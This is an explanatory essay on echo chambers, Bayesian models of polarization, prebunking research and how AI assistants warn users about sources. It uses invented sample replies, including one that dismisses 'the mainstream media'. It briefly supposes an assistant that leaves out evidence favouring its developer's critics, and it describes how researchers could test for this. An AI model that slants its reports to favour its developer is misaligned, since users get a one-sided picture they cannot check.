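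The theory also gave believers a way to discount the number of people denying it. Agreement between the police, reporters and the restaurant's owner would normally be strong evidence, because each could have found out separately. But if one conspiracy controls them all, their denials are worth no more than a single denial. Nguyen calls this an inversion of the mistake of counting copies, because believers treat independent opinions as copies of a single opinion.

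### When a denial is evidence of a lie

Liars deny things, so a denial can be evidence of lying. Suppose a member of the group has a credence of 0.30 that the outlets are lying about a story, and thinks that lying outlets would deny the story 95% of the time. The effect of a denial on that credence then depends on how often the member thinks honest outlets would deny the story.

Honest outlets might deny the story only half the time, perhaps because they often lack the facts and say nothing. A denial would then be 1.9 times as likely from liars as from honest outlets, and it should raise H to 0.45. But if the story is false, honest outlets that look into it will say so. If they would deny it 90% of the time, a denial is only 1.06 times as likely from liars, and H should rise to 0.31.

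| Chance that honest outlets would deny the story | H after a denial | H after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The error in disagreement reinforcement is usually to overlook that honest critics would also deny the story. If a member asks only whether liars would deny it, the answer is always yes, and her mistake grows with each denial. If she treats five denials as independent, the probability of H becomes 0.91 on the first assumption and 0.36 on the second.

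A denial can support H only if silence would have counted against it. This is because a believer's credence beforehand must be the average of her credences after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, as Ana's was before Smith predicted what Jones would say. A believer who would take both a denial and silence as signs of guilt is therefore reasoning inconsistently.

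In some circumstances the reasoning is sound. Nguyen observes that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have been wise to believe that most people were corrupt and out to undermine her true beliefs. Suppose she had seen the party's men beat a neighbour, and a newspaper then denied it. An honest paper would probably not have denied it, so the denial would have been evidence that the paper was dishonest. But she could draw this conclusion only because she had separate evidence of the beating.

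Pizzagate's believers had no such evidence, but they were convinced the story was true. Because honest outlets rarely deny true stories, the denials made the outlets look dishonest to them. What people already believe about a claim affects how they judge whoever contradicts it.

### Judging a claim and its source together

Suppose Ben is 90% confident that his town's water is safe, and he meets a chemist nobody has warned him about. He thinks it equally likely that she is always right about water or that she is no more accurate than chance. She says the water is unsafe. By Bayes' theorem, his confidence that the water is safe should fall to 75%, and his confidence that she is reliable should fall from 50% to 17%. If he had initially thought the water equally likely to be safe or unsafe, her statement would not have changed his trust in her.

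Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, tested whether people judge claims by their source and also judge sources by their claims. In one experiment, participants read claims on six topics and rated how convincing each was from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning who had made it. For example, they read that a good remedy for a severe cough was either plenty to drink, which most people expect, or valium, which they don't. Some participants then learned that the speaker, "Michael", was a clinical nurse specialist, while others learned that he was a drug addict. In a second experiment, participants rated Michael's reliability, read his claim and then rated his reliability again.

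The researchers recruited the first participants mostly through email lists at Lund University in Sweden, then repeated both experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The table shows the average change in rating.

| Participants | Belief, reliable source | Belief, unreliable source | Trust, expected claim | Trust, unexpected claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Lund (99 for belief, 131 for trust) | +1.84 | −0.72 | +0.45 | −1.12 |
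| Mechanical Turk (79 for each) | +2.23 | −1.73 | +0.51 | −0.20 |

The last figure is too uncertain to show whether trust fell in the second sample. The other results fit the prediction that people's judgments of a claim and of its source affect each other.

In a final experiment with 416 people, reliability was never mentioned. Some participants read that Michael had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated how convincing they found a neutral claim from him about a new medicine. They rated it 0.64 points more convincing after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. A third group read only the neutral claim, and its ratings did not differ clearly from those of either other group.

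Participants in the Lund sample trusted speakers less for saying something that sounded unlikely, even though nobody had told them the claims were false. Collins and colleagues think this could drive political groups apart, because people hear unlikely-sounding claims far more often than they catch anyone in a lie. However, participants read only a sentence or two about strangers and rated them immediately, so the experiments don't show how long such distrust lasts or how it spreads when people talk to one another.

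The figures for unreliable sources were negative, meaning that people's belief in a claim fell after an unreliable speaker asserted it. If they had thought he was merely guessing, their belief should have stayed the same. They responded as if his word were evidence of the opposite, which Collins and colleagues call anti-reliability.

### Groups that discount evidence from people who disagree

Formal models can show what would happen if whole groups reasoned in these ways. O'Connor and Weatherall's *Scientific Polarization* (2017) begins with a dispute among doctors over Lyme disease, a tick-borne infection. Some believe it can persist after a short course of antibiotics and that patients need much longer treatment. Most disagree. Each side sees the other's evidence but discounts it, because one side regards its opponents as quacks and the other suspects them of serving industry. O'Connor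 and Weatherall asked whether such a split could arise among honest researchers who share all their data.

Their model can be pictured as doctors choosing between two treatments. Every doctor knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the doctors know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random credence that B is better. In every round, doctors whose credence is above 0.5 give B to a fixed number of patients, while the rest give A and learn nothing new from it. All the doctors then see everyone's results and revise their credences.

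If the doctors trusted each other completely, they would use Bayes' theorem. O'Connor and Weatherall instead use Jeffrey's rule, which allows for evidence that may not be genuine. Suppose Ian tells Jill that he obtained results E. Her new credence that B is better is

P(B better | E) × q + P(B better | not E) × (1 − q),

where q is her credence that Ian's results are real. She sets q by how far apart their opinions are:

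q = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P(E)).

Here d is the gap between their credences, m controls how quickly distrust grows with the gap, and P(E) is how likely Jill thought the results were before Ian reported them. If P(E) is 0.75 and m is 2, a gap of 0.25 gives a q of 0.875, so she is fairly sure the results are real. At a gap of 0.5, q falls to 0.75, the same as P(E), so his report doesn't change her credence. In a second version of the model, q keeps falling as the gap grows, so a report from someone with very different views moves her credence in the opposite direction from the one the results support.

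O'Connor and Weatherall varied the size of the group from 2 to 20, B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.8, the number of patients per round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3. They ran each combination 1,000 times. With m at 0, the doctors always agreed in the end, usually on the truth. In the version where doctors merely ignore distant colleagues, 50% of runs across all settings ended in a permanent split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the wrong treatment. O'Connor and Weatherall caution against reading much into these percentages, since they depend on the settings. More distrust led to more splits, and to more doctors holding the false belief when a split occurred. Runs of the second version split slightly more often and usually produced more false beliefs.

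People's beliefs can move further apart even while everyone is moving towards the truth. In one example, two doctors start with confidence of 0.6 and 0.3 in treatment B, and the first gets good results with it. Her confidence rises to 0.88, but the second doctor discounts her report, so his rises only to 0.45. The gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so he will discount her next report more heavily.

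The permanent splits occur only if doctors ignore a colleague's evidence once their beliefs are far enough apart. With m at 1, no gap is large enough for that, and the doctors always agree eventually, though it takes them two or three times as long as with no distrust. With m at 1.1, a doctor at 0.04 already ignores evidence from a colleague at 0.99. O'Connor and Weatherall tried other formulas for distrust and found the same condition. The splits also last because the doctors who doubt B never try it, so they never get results of their own, which they would trust completely.

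Everyone in the model is honest and competent, so ignoring a colleague can only do harm. In reality, some sources deserve to be ignored. O'Connor and Weatherall mention the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies set up in 1954 and which selectively shared misleading results. They suggest that scientists could instead doubt sources whose results persistently differ from most others'. This would identify such a committee without penalizing people for their opinions.

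This model supports Nguyen's view that a community could develop a damaging pattern of trust without anyone planning it, because nobody in the model leads a faction, predicts criticism or tells others whom to distrust.

### Groups whose trust changes as they talk

Jill's distrust of Ian depends only on how far apart their beliefs are at the moment, so she doesn't keep track of his record. *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization* (Olsson, 2013) describes a program called Laputa in which people also learn whom to trust. They send one another messages for or against a single claim, p. Each person has a credence in p and a probability distribution over how reliable each source is, from always wrong (0) to always right (1). If t is the mean of that distribution, a message for p multiplies the listener's odds on p by t/(1 − t), and a message against p divides them by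 the same amount.

A source with a trust level (t) of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a report from a source below 0.5 is evidence for the opposite. If Ben has a credence of 0.9 that the water is safe and gives the newspaper a t of 0.38, a report that the water is unsafe should raise his credence to 0.94. The program also uses Bayes' theorem to revise trust, so a source gains trust when it reports something the listener already thought likely and loses trust when it reports something they thought unlikely.

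| | Expected message | Surprising message |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | Belief strengthens, trust rises | Belief weakens, trust falls |
| Distrusted source | Belief weakens, trust rises | Belief strengthens, trust falls |

When a source Ben distrusts contradicts him, he therefore becomes surer of his view and more suspicious of the source. This is disagreement reinforcement, even though no insider predicted the criticism.

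Distrust can divide people who began by agreeing. In one of Olsson's simulations, two people lean towards p but distrust each other. Both argue for p, and each takes the other's argument as a reason to doubt p. One of them stays confident enough to argue for p again, and her argument convinces the other that p is false. When he says so, she takes that as support for p. They end up certain of opposite conclusions and trusting each other less than before, even though both said what they believed throughout.

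Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, used Laputa to simulate groups of 50 people under 285 combinations of initial belief and trust. Every group split to some degree, and most split as far as possible. Groups still split when the researchers stopped people from repeating a message without new information, and when they kept trust fixed, so changes in trust speed up the division but don't cause it. They concluded that the model leaves out part of rationality. People should trust their own investigations less when they disagree with someone as careful as themselves, but nobody in Laputa responds to disagreement that way.

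Olsson (2020), in *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, replies that groups also split when nobody investigates anything, so lower trust in one's own investigations could not prevent it. He blames the assumptions that people judge a message partly by how expected it is, and that they allow for a source being systematically wrong rather than just unreliable. In his example, John has a credence of 0.25 in p and a t of 0.46 for a source, while Mary has a credence of 0.75 and a t of 0.54. When the source says p, the rule above raises Mary's credence to 0.78 and lowers John's to 0.22. If the source keeps repeating itself, they approach certainty in opposite directions. Olsson considers this rational because both follow Bayes' theorem from coherent starting points. But coherence alone doesn't make John's initial suspicion of the source reasonable, and in this example that suspicion moves him in the wrong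 direction.

Collins and colleagues' experiments suggest that people do sometimes treat a source as anti-reliable, at least when a text calls him a drug addict. Laputa models groups of sources less realistically, because its members treat their sources as independent. Its creators defend this assumption by arguing that people don't usually suspect everyone they talk to of conspiring, but Pizzagate's believers did. In Laputa, a person who mildly trusted several sources could change her mind if they all contradicted her, whereas someone who thought they were conspiring would count them as a single source.

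### Self-sealing beliefs

After Welch's arrest, the political scientist Michael Barkun told Nuckols that such theories are "closed systems of ideas", which no evidence can persuade a believer to give up. Such systems are usually called self-sealing. A set of beliefs is self-sealing about a claim if it gives the believer a reason to explain away any contrary evidence they could realistically meet. The believer therefore never assigns that evidence a likelihood ratio below 1 for the claim.

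Suppose a Pizzagate believer was 60% confident in the theory before Welch's visit. If asked then, he might have said that a searcher would report finding nothing 15% of the time if the theory were true, because the searcher might miss the children or be part of the plot. If the theory were false, a searcher would always report finding nothing. Welch's report should then have lowered the believer's confidence to about 18%. If he instead decides afterwards that the conspirators were bound to send an actor, he raises the 15% to 100% and stays 60% confident, and he can do the same with the next searcher.

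Disagreement reinforcement doesn't require this. The opponent of the Nazis could grow more confident each time a party newspaper attacked her views, and still change her mind if friends she trusted showed her that she was wrong.

A stubborn person may admit that the evidence against him is good and still refuse to change his mind, so he already falls short of his own standards. Someone with self-sealing beliefs can use his other beliefs to answer each objection, and may see himself as the only person following the evidence.

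Great confidence isn't self-sealing either. Pallavicini and colleagues give the example of a person who is convinced that people cannot fly without assistance. She would dismiss almost any report to the contrary, and might never meet evidence strong enough to change her mind. But she could describe evidence that would force her to reconsider, such as repeated flights in front of her with no wires or machinery. In Laputa, by contrast, a person whose credence reaches exactly 1 can never lower it.

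The same theory can be self-sealing for one believer and not for another. Some believers called Welch an actor, and they could dismiss anyone else who searched the restaurant and found nothing in the same way. Welch went to look for himself, and when he found no children, he conceded at least that his information had been poor.

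## Telling a useful warning from one that closes off correction

Some sources deserve distrust. Nguyen grants that an opponent of the Nazis was right to distrust most people around her, and a friend who warned her about the party's newspapers would have helped her. If a person or group supports therapy meant to change people's sexual orientation, Nguyen himself discounts what they say on every social or moral topic, because nobody can judge each speaker from scratch.

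An AI assistant that never warned anyone would therefore fail its users. Suppose Ana asks about a lump in her neck, and the assistant's search returns a page by a company that sells bleach as a cancer cure. The assistant should tell her about the company before she reads the page. But Ben's friends may also have meant well when they warned him about the newspaper, and their warning left him unable to learn that his water contained lead.

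### Whether echo chambers are always bad

Philosophers disagree about whether a group harms its members by shutting out people who really are unreliable. Lackey (2021), in *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology*, argues that echo chambers are not a problem in themselves. In an earlier article, she imagined learning about climate change from a reputable scientist and concluded that also consulting a denier would only risk giving her false beliefs. In her view, the quality of what people hear is what matters. Levy, in *Echoes of covid misinformation*, similarly argues that echo chambers are not to blame for the partisan split over lockdowns, masks and vaccines, even if they helped cause it.

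Lackey counts any network where dissenting voices are absent or drowned out as an echo chamber, so her definition includes some networks that Nguyen would call bubbles. Her reasoning still applies to echo chambers in Nguyen's sense if the members' distrust of outsiders happens to be accurate.

In *What's so bad about echo chambers?* (2023), Ranalli and Malcom argue that even an echo chamber full of true beliefs harms its members. They imagine a woman who believes in climate change, relies on good sources and ignores everyone who denies it. If somebody tells her that the melting of Arctic ice is part of a natural cycle, she may be unable to explain what is wrong with that claim, because she has never taken such arguments seriously. Ranalli and Malcom say she lacks "criticism-answering reasons", which would make her belief more durable because it would no longer depend on her staying among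 people who share it.

One objection is that she would learn more from reading climate science than from searching sceptics' blogs for mistakes. Ranalli and Malcom reply that they aren't telling her to read the blogs. Someone outside the echo chamber can decide that the blogs aren't worth the time, whereas a member has lost the opportunity to engage with them seriously.

Carey and Ventham think that everyone is in many echo chambers at once, so they doubt that anybody stands outside them in the way this reply requires. They also object that Ranalli and Malcom treat trivial and important beliefs alike. Someone who will hear nothing against Nintendo's games consoles loses much less than someone who believes in a global conspiracy. Constant openness has drawbacks too, and Carey and Ventham cite an American manual from 1944 that advised saboteurs to slow organisations down by reopening decisions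 already made. They would rather drop the question of whether echo chambers are bad and ask when it is appropriate to distrust someone.

Ranalli and Malcom point out that even an accurate warning can have a drawback. If the assistant tells Ana only that the bleach company is lying, she will be right about the company but unable to answer a friend who repeats its claims. She could answer him if the assistant also explained why bleach can't cure cancer.

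### Dismissing an argument without finding the flaw

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a kind of closed-mindedness in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that people can know something, find no flaw in an argument against it, and still dismiss the argument without losing their knowledge. He also thinks this can be easier for amateurs than for experts.

Suppose a shopkeeper and an epidemiologist are each 99% sure that smoking causes cancer, and both read an article that denies it. The shopkeeper knows little about statistics, so he probably wouldn't find a flaw in the article even if it had one. Say he has an 80% chance of finding no flaw if smoking causes cancer and a 90% chance if it doesn't. Finding none should then lower his confidence only to 98.9%. The epidemiologist has just a 5% chance of finding no flaw if smoking causes cancer and a 90% chance if it doesn't, so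 finding none should lower her confidence to about 85%.

Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, agrees that an amateur can dismiss such an article, but for a different reason. The shopkeeper can point out that medical experts agree about smoking and that the tobacco industry paid the article's authors. Fantl thinks the shopkeeper may not need even that much, because people can sometimes know a claim is true just because it seems obvious. Ballantyne objects that an amateur has seen too little of the evidence on a specialised topic for his sense of what is obvious to be reliable. He adds that Fantl's principle applies only to people who know the truth, but people who merely think they know it, as Ben does, will feel equally entitled to use it.

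Fantl later argued that people need strongly held beliefs to resist fake news and open minds to escape echo chambers, so they can't be well prepared for both. Vavova (2023), in *Open-Mindedness, Rational Confidence, and Belief Change*, replies that new evidence can easily change a confident belief. Someone who has looked at a coin and seen heads on both sides is almost certain that the second toss will land heads. If the first toss lands tails, her confidence should drop to about 0.5. By contrast, someone who thinks a coin is slightly biased, and has 0.51 confidence in heads, should hardly change his mind after one tails.

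An assistant therefore can't count on protecting users by making them more confident of the truth. Vavova also thinks that open-mindedness can lead people into an echo chamber as easily as out of one. An open-minded person who reads a pamphlet blaming the US government for the attacks of 11 September 2001 might miss the flaw in its argument, go to a meeting to learn more, and come away convinced. She recommends teaching people to recognise bad arguments, which helps whether or not they already have an opinion.

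### Poisoning the well

An older name for discrediting a speaker in advance is "poisoning the wells". In 1864 the English clergyman Charles Kingsley accused the Catholic clergy of not valuing truth for its own sake. John Henry Newman, a Catholic priest, used the phrase to complain that readers would now suspect anything he said in reply.

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher who studied fallacies, argued in *Poisoning the Well* (2006) that poisoning the well goes beyond a personal attack because it tries to silence opponents by denying them their turn in the discussion. Walton accepted that attacks on a speaker's character can be fair, as when a lawyer shows that a witness has lied before. The jury still hears the witness and can compare the testimony with other evidence.

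### Prebunking

Psychologists who prebunk misinformation also try to influence people before they hear the other side. They often compare the method to vaccination. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes two steps. Psychologists first warn people that somebody will try to mislead them, then show them a weakened example of the misleading message and refute it.

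Like prebunking, Begby's evidential preemption starts with a prediction of what others will say. The main difference is that prebunking includes a refutation, whereas the pundit Bill O'Reilly gave no evidence against the explanation he told his viewers to expect. But a dishonest speaker can supply a bad refutation, and people who know little about the subject may not notice, so they can't tell honest prebunking from manipulation by its form alone.

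Roozenbeek and colleagues warned people about techniques instead of particular claims. They made five videos of about 90 seconds each on emotional language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. The videos used fictional, humorous examples to avoid provoking political loyalties. In five trials with 5,416 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique in question.

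The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| What the video improved | Range across the five videos |
|---|---|
| Recognising the technique | 0.28 to 0.68 |
| Telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones | 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Choosing which posts to share | 0.10 to 0.22 |

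The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used. Their 11,432 answers were correct slightly more often than 11,200 answers from similar users who had not seen the videos. The effect was 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. If about half of people normally answer correctly, an effect of 0.09 is a gain of 4 or 5 percentage points.

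People who recognise a manipulative technique don't necessarily end up with more accurate beliefs. Some of the manipulative posts in the trials made no false claims, and an accurate report can use emotional language. A viewer who had learned to distrust emotional language might dismiss an angry but correct article about lead in the water.

### Whether warnings lower belief in true news

Suppose Ana reads ten true headlines and ten false ones, and believes eight of the true and four of the false. After a warning, she believes six of the true and two of the false. She believes fewer false headlines because she has become more sceptical of everything, but she is no better at telling true from false. In psychology, "discrimination" is the ability to tell true from false, and "response bias" is the general tendency to answer "true" or "false".

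General scepticism does more harm when most news is true. If Ana read 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, the same change would lead her to believe two fewer false headlines and 18 fewer true ones.

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, browser games that teach players how people produce misinformation. When the true and fake items were comparable, the games didn't make players better at telling true news from fake, and players rated all news as more false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues (2020), in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Hoes and colleagues (2024) found a similar side effect from fact-checks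 and from tips on judging news.

However, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the earlier reanalysis. The 2025 meta-analysis probably gives the better estimate of the average effect because it covers far more people. But two of its co-authors, Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, also helped create the YouTube videos. A good average effect also doesn't show that every warning is harmless.

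A warning's side effects may depend on what comes with it. Pennycook and colleagues (2024) found that teaching people about emotional manipulation helped them tell true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried a different reminder, that persuasive language doesn't prove a claim false. They used a language model to help identify the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims and wrote a briefing about the most common ones.

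They then randomly assigned 749 American adults to five groups, which received the briefing and the reminder, only the briefing, only the reminder, a prompt about accuracy, or nothing. Everyone rated 20 claims from 1 to 7 for believability. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider in the group that received both the briefing and the reminder than in the group that received nothing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On unfamiliar topics it was 0.42 points wider, which is less likely to be due to chance. Average belief in true claims was 5.08 or 5.09 in all five groups, so the briefing did not make people cynical, even without the reminder. But fewer people finished the versions that taught the strategies (85% compared with 92%), and those who did may have been unusually motivated.

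### Source labels and warnings from AI

Most of these trials warned people about techniques or misinformation in general, but an assistant will often have to warn about a particular source. Aslett and colleagues (2022) tested source warnings with a browser extension that displayed reliability ratings beside news sites in search results and social media feeds. After three weeks, they detected no average change in how much news people read from unreliable sites, though the heaviest readers of those sites may have improved their habits. The ratings also did not reduce belief in false claims about covid. Labels on individual claims seem to work better. Martel and Rand (2024) found them effective even among people who distrust fact-checkers.

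Claim labels can also do harm when they are wrong. DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people a language model's verdicts on political headlines. On average, the verdicts did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, and they lowered belief in true headlines that the model had wrongly labelled false. People may also come to depend on the AI for each new judgement. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) studied people who discussed news with an AI, and its title states the main result.

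Warnings can make language models too sceptical as well. Guo and colleagues gave their briefing to Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, and scored it on claims for which it reported having no relevant facts. Without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, but its rating of false claims did not fall. With the reminder, it rated true claims higher than before and false ones lower. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, improved with or without the reminder.

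*Beyond Belief* (2026) describes similar experiments on three smaller models. Most of the warnings and examples changed the models' response bias more than their discrimination. On one model, even messages about unrelated subjects increased scepticism. On another, examples of AI-written misinformation worsened discrimination, while a plain warning or a set of fact-checked examples improved it.

Current assistants run on much stronger models, which may not react this way. But a developer who adds a warning about misinformation to a system prompt should check how the assistant then treats true reports, because it could pass any excess suspicion on to its users.

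### Five tests for a warning

A user can judge a warning partly by how widely it applies. Suppose Ana is 80% confident that her water is safe, and three newspapers that are each right 70% of the time independently report that it is unsafe. Her confidence should fall to 24%. If an assistant has convinced her that one of the papers is only guessing, the other two reports should still lower her confidence to 42%. If it has convinced her that all newspapers are only guessing, her confidence stays at 80%. A warning about a whole class of speakers can also discredit the people most likely to notice that the warning is wrong.

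The assistant should give reasons that Ana can check for herself and that would be hard to produce against an honest source. For example, if it tells her that a newspaper has retracted its last two reports on water, she can look for the retractions, whereas anyone can call a newspaper biased.

An assistant should apply the same standard to every side. The simulated doctors in O'Connor and Weatherall's model went wrong because they distrusted colleagues for holding different opinions. An assistant would make the same mistake if it warned about a left-wing paper but not about a right-wing one with an equally poor record. It should also hold itself to that standard, since it too makes mistakes and its developer has its own interests.

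The assistant should also tell Ana what would change its verdict. Pizzagate believers could dismiss the gunman's failure to find any children because they were free to decide afterwards what it meant. An assistant that distrusts a newspaper's reports on water could say in advance that it will reconsider if an independent laboratory confirms them.

Finally, she should be able to inspect the source. With a link and a fair summary, she can compare the warning with what the source published and, if the source is wrong, try to work out why.

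A false warning could pass all of these tests. They show only how easily a user could discover the mistake.

### The tests applied to four replies

Here are four invented replies to a user who has asked whether to believe a report. The first concerns a fabricated news site:

"The *Northfield Herald* isn't a real newspaper. Somebody registered the site three weeks ago, and the council's published minutes show that the meeting it describes never happened. I wouldn't rely on anything there, so I haven't linked to it. If the council tells you the meeting did take place, I'm wrong about this story."

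The next is about a partisan newspaper whose figures are accurate. The assistant has just quoted an opposition paper without any such caution:

"Be careful with the *Tribune*'s report on hospital waiting times. The paper has endorsed the governing party at every election since 1990."

Another reply dismisses most of the press:

"The mainstream media will tell you this vaccine is safe, but they live off advertising from drug companies. You're better off not reading them."

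In the last, the assistant discusses a critic of the company that made it:

"The engineer who accuses my developer of hiding safety tests lost her job there last year and is suing for compensation. Here are her report, the company's answer and the court file. If the missing tests turn up in court, that would support her. My developer has a stake in this, which is worth bearing in mind."

| Subject of the reply | Narrow | Checkable reasons | Same standard for all | Says what would change the verdict | Source open to inspection |
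|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated site | No | Yes | Yes | For this story | Partly |
| Partisan newspaper | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "The mainstream media" | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Critic of the developer | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The reply about the mainstream media does badly on every test. A user could check that drug companies advertise in newspapers, but this wouldn't show that any report about the vaccine was false. The assistant also predicts what the press will say and attacks its motives, so it uses both forms of evidential preemption. If the user takes the assistant's advice and stops reading newspapers, she is unlikely to find out that the assistant was wrong.

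The tests give conflicting results for the other replies. The warning about the *Northfield Herald* is sound, but it covers more than the misleading caution about the *Tribune* and makes the source harder to inspect. Its breadth is reasonable because the site is three weeks old, has invented a council meeting, and has no record of honest reporting to weigh against that. Broader warnings need more evidence, and one false story would not justify the same verdict on an established newspaper.

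Leaving out the link may protect the user from a scam, but it makes the assistant's description harder to check. The assistant could instead quote the relevant passage so she can compare it with the council's minutes without visiting the site.

The caution about the *Tribune* is narrow, and its reason is true and easy to check. It still misleads, because the paper's loyalties don't make its figures wrong. The assistant could treat both sides equally by adding the same caution to every partisan paper, but that might lower belief in accurate reports from all of them, as the general warning did in Clayton and colleagues' experiment. The assistant would do better to mention the endorsement and add that the figures match the official ones.

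The reply about the engineer looks the best of the four, but it could still be unfair. If two of her colleagues had confirmed her account and the assistant left this out, everything in the reply would be true, but the user would get a one-sided picture. The company would also want people to know about the lawsuit whether or not she was right, so its assistant mentioning the lawsuit is little evidence against her.

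Ana can't tell from one conversation whether the assistant treats its developer's critics more harshly than critics of other companies. A researcher could find out by asking it about similar accusations against a dozen companies, including the developer, and comparing the answers.

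## How people leave echo chambers, and whether outside evidence helps

Nguyen holds that exposure to outside sources breaks an epistemic bubble like Ana's but is useless against an echo chamber like Ben's, and may strengthen it. If so, the common advice to read the other side's newspapers won't help people like Ben, who need help most.

Nguyen's claim follows naturally from his definitions, but it is also a prediction about how people behave. If he is right, people who distrust a source should keep their opinions and trust the source no more than before, no matter how much of it they see. Several research teams have tested something close to this prediction by paying or persuading people to follow media they would normally avoid.

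The people in these experiments were mostly ordinary partisans, and nobody established that they belonged to echo chambers in Nguyen's sense. The results therefore show how outside evidence affects people who somewhat distrust its source, but they are only weak evidence of how it affects members of a close-knit group that demands distrust.

### Paying people to follow the other side

*Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) reports the result that best fits the prediction. The researchers surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week, and offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other side. Republicans who received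 the offer became more conservative, by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy opinions. For the 53 Republicans who could answer every question about the messages, the estimate was 0.60 points. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but that change could easily be due to chance.

This could be disagreement reinforcement, but Bail and colleagues measured opinions about policy, not trust, and they could not identify the cause. Some Republicans may have thought the liberal politicians were lying, while others may have thought they were sincere and disliked what they said.

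The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla got a different result with television. *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that they recruited 763 people who watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week. Of these viewers, 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the American journalism magazine CJR (2022). *Changing the channel*, in Yale Alumni Magazine, reports that the researchers paid 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead during September 2020 and quizzed them weekly to check that they did. The paid viewers watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

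After nearly four weeks, the paid viewers were still firmly conservative, and their attitudes to policing, race and climate change had barely changed. But compared with the viewers who had not been paid, they were more supportive of voting by mail, less likely to believe that Democrats were stealing the election with fraudulent ballots, and more critical of Donald Trump. They also thought less of Fox and were more likely to agree that it would not report a mistake by Trump. Their opinion of CNN did not improve.

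The Fox viewers learned from CNN without coming to like it any better. Broockman and Kalla's explanation is that partisan networks leave out whatever embarrasses their own side. Fox had told its viewers almost nothing about how much higher covid infection rates were in America than in other countries, and CNN gave them that information. In Nguyen's terms, the viewers were partly in a bubble, and they learned what they had been missing once they were exposed to it, as he says people in bubbles do. Any distrust they felt towards CNN was not strong enough to stop them learning from it.

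When the payments ended, most of the viewers stopped watching CNN, and two months later their opinions had returned almost completely to where they started. This is discouraging, but it differs from what Nguyen predicts, because the viewers accepted some of the outside evidence when they saw it. Its effects faded after they went back to their usual source.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed what people saw without asking them to follow anyone new. For three months around the 2020 election, they showed a random half of 23,377 consenting users fewer posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups. Such posts made up 36.2% of what the treated users saw, compared with 53.7% for the others. Posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because sources with no clear leaning filled more of the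 gap.

The more varied feed had no measurable effect on eight main outcomes, which included hostility to the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. None of the eight outcomes measured trust in news sources, so the experiment cannot show whether distrust was the obstacle. The lack of effect also counts against the other half of Nguyen's claim, since a more varied feed should have changed the minds of people who were only in a bubble. But political posts and news each made up only about 7% of the typical user's feed, so the experiment may have barely changed what people learned about politics.

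### Experiments that measure trust

In *The consequences of online partisan media*, Guess, Barberá and colleagues (2021) asked a third of 1,037 Americans to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to use the left-leaning *HuffPost*. The rest were a control group. Neither site had much effect on political opinions, but trust in the mainstream media fell in both the Fox News and *HuffPost* groups, and the researchers could still detect the fall up to a year later.

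That finding fits Jamieson and Cappella's account of Limbaugh's audience, and it suggests that partisan media can affect trust for longer than they affect opinions. The experiment doesn't show whether attacks on other journalists caused the fall in trust, or whether people grew cynical after seeing slanted news. University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* puts the extra reading in the first week at about two minutes a day for the Fox group and 50 seconds for the *HuffPost* group. A year of lower trust is a large effect for so little extra reading, so the result needs to be replicated.

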